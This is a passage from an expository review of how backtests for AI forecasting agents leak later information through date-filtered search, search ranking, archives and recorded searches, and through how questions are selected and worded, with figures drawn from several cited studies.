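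Chai and colleagues prefer to block too much rather than too little, since an agent can usually find similar evidence elsewhere but stops reasoning once it has the answer. That is sensible, but a filter that is given the answer tends to remove old articles whose predictions were correct and keep those whose predictions were wrong, so what the agent reads still depends on the outcome. This would usually make the agent look worse than it is. In principle, an agent could also learn something from which pages it can't open.

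The filtered scores had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on live questions. But the 11 points in that comparison came from only five methods in a single week, and the filtered scores could all be too high or too low and still correlate strongly with the live ones.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combined four defences against leaks. The search engine filtered by date, a language model checked the content of the results, the data tools cut off their series at the forecast date, and the system blocked web addresses where the outcome might appear. A second language model then audited 2,272 search results. According to this audit, the content check had caught 320 of 341 leaks but had also discarded 30% of the clean results.

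The audit found that only 1.5% of the results the agent saw were leaks. But an agent reads many results per question, and at least one leak got through for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search (18%). These figures are approximate because both models made mistakes. For example, the auditor flagged an article because it linked to a later report, although the article itself contained no later information. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* audited individual claims and also found substantial leakage with unfiltered search results.

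### Archives and recorded searches

Testers can search a stored copy of the old web instead of trying to remove later information from today's. *Hindcast* (2026) uses Reddit posts that an archive saved when people posted them, so later edits and deletions have no effect. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million stored news articles, which its developers chose after finding faults in the date filter of Brave, a commercial search engine. It releases articles by publication date, which is slightly less safe than using the capture date because a crawler may collect an article after an editor has updated it.

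A search tool that returns only old pages can still leak later information through its ranking. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that the search tool of one existing benchmark, BTF-2, returns only stored pages but orders them by a live Google search. Pages that later events made prominent can therefore rise to the top. The same paper describes an archive that avoids this. It contains about 20 million news pages captured before the as-of date and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before that date. It ranks them with a simple word-matching formula whose statistics come only from those texts.

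*OWE-Bench* tested how much the ranking matters in its own snapshot service. The service returned none of 1,100 items created after the cutoffs, and later or undatable content appeared in only 4 of 600 audited search sessions. Yet it slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent later, about as much as a live search does, so restricting a search to old content is not enough to reproduce the results an old search engine would have given.

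A recorded search does. *ForecastGym* (2026) runs its searches on the as-of date and saves what comes back. The difference from a date filter is easy to write down. If t is the as-of date and T is the later date of the test, the two methods give the agent

date filter: results of a search at T, keeping those with a date ≤ t

recorded search: results of a search at t

The date filter makes two kinds of error. It drops undated pages that were available at t, and it keeps pages that were rewritten after t but still carry an earlier date, such as a game preview that now reports the final score. The recorded search avoids both errors because it doesn't depend on page dates, and it also preserves the order in which results were ranked at t.

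Someone has to make the recording before the outcome is known, so the method can't supply evidence for a backtest set in a period that nobody recorded. A recording also holds results only for the queries that someone ran, so an agent can't get results for other queries. None of these defences, from filters to recordings, removes an outcome that the model learned in training.

### Questions that give away their answers

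The last kind of leak comes from question selection, and a forecaster can exploit it without remembering the answer or searching for it. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone asks in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. In 2025, a tester includes the question in a backtest because its answer is known. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody in 2025 could have known that the answer was "yes". A forecaster who knows the year of the test can therefore deduce that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health.

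The same reasoning applies whenever only one answer can be settled early. A dataset by Halawi and co-authors contains questions that had resolved by January 2024, drawn from a pool that included whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not be confirmed until 2036, so if that question had resolved by January 2024, the answer must be "yes".

Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way. In a second dataset, by Tao and co-authors, knowing that a question had resolved by August 2024 made the answer trivial for at least 10% of the questions. If a forecaster that would otherwise have a Brier score of 0.20 on these questions deduces every answer, its overall score improves by only about 0.008 in the first dataset and 0.02 in the second. That is still enough to reorder closely matched systems if some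 exploit the clue and others don't.

Writing questions after the event creates a more serious problem. Dai and co-authors used a language model to turn news articles into questions that someone could supposedly have asked earlier. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and the detail suggests that a body was found. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, though they call this judgement subjective.

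They also measured how well the questions' wording alone predicts the answers. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from the dataset and tested it on later ones, without giving it any documents. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and up to 80% of the four-option questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was only 55% on questions that people had written for Metaculus and 59% on those written for Manifold. A model from 2021 could hardly contain information about the later events, so it must have picked up patterns in how the dataset's questions were written.

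Testers can avoid the early resolution problem by using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. This rules out the question about the Queen until 2026. For questions written from news reports, some researchers add altered versions with the opposite answer, which balances the answers but leaves the questions just as oddly specific.

It also can't restore questions that nobody thinks to write afterwards. If a company closes in early 2025, its third-quarter revenue will be zero. Someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster for that figure in 2024, but a question writer working from later news will rarely include it, because the press has stopped covering the company. Testers can avoid this by collecting questions before the outcomes are known, as ForecastBench does. They still have to wait until each question's deadline before scoring it,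 or the early resolutions will cause the first problem again.
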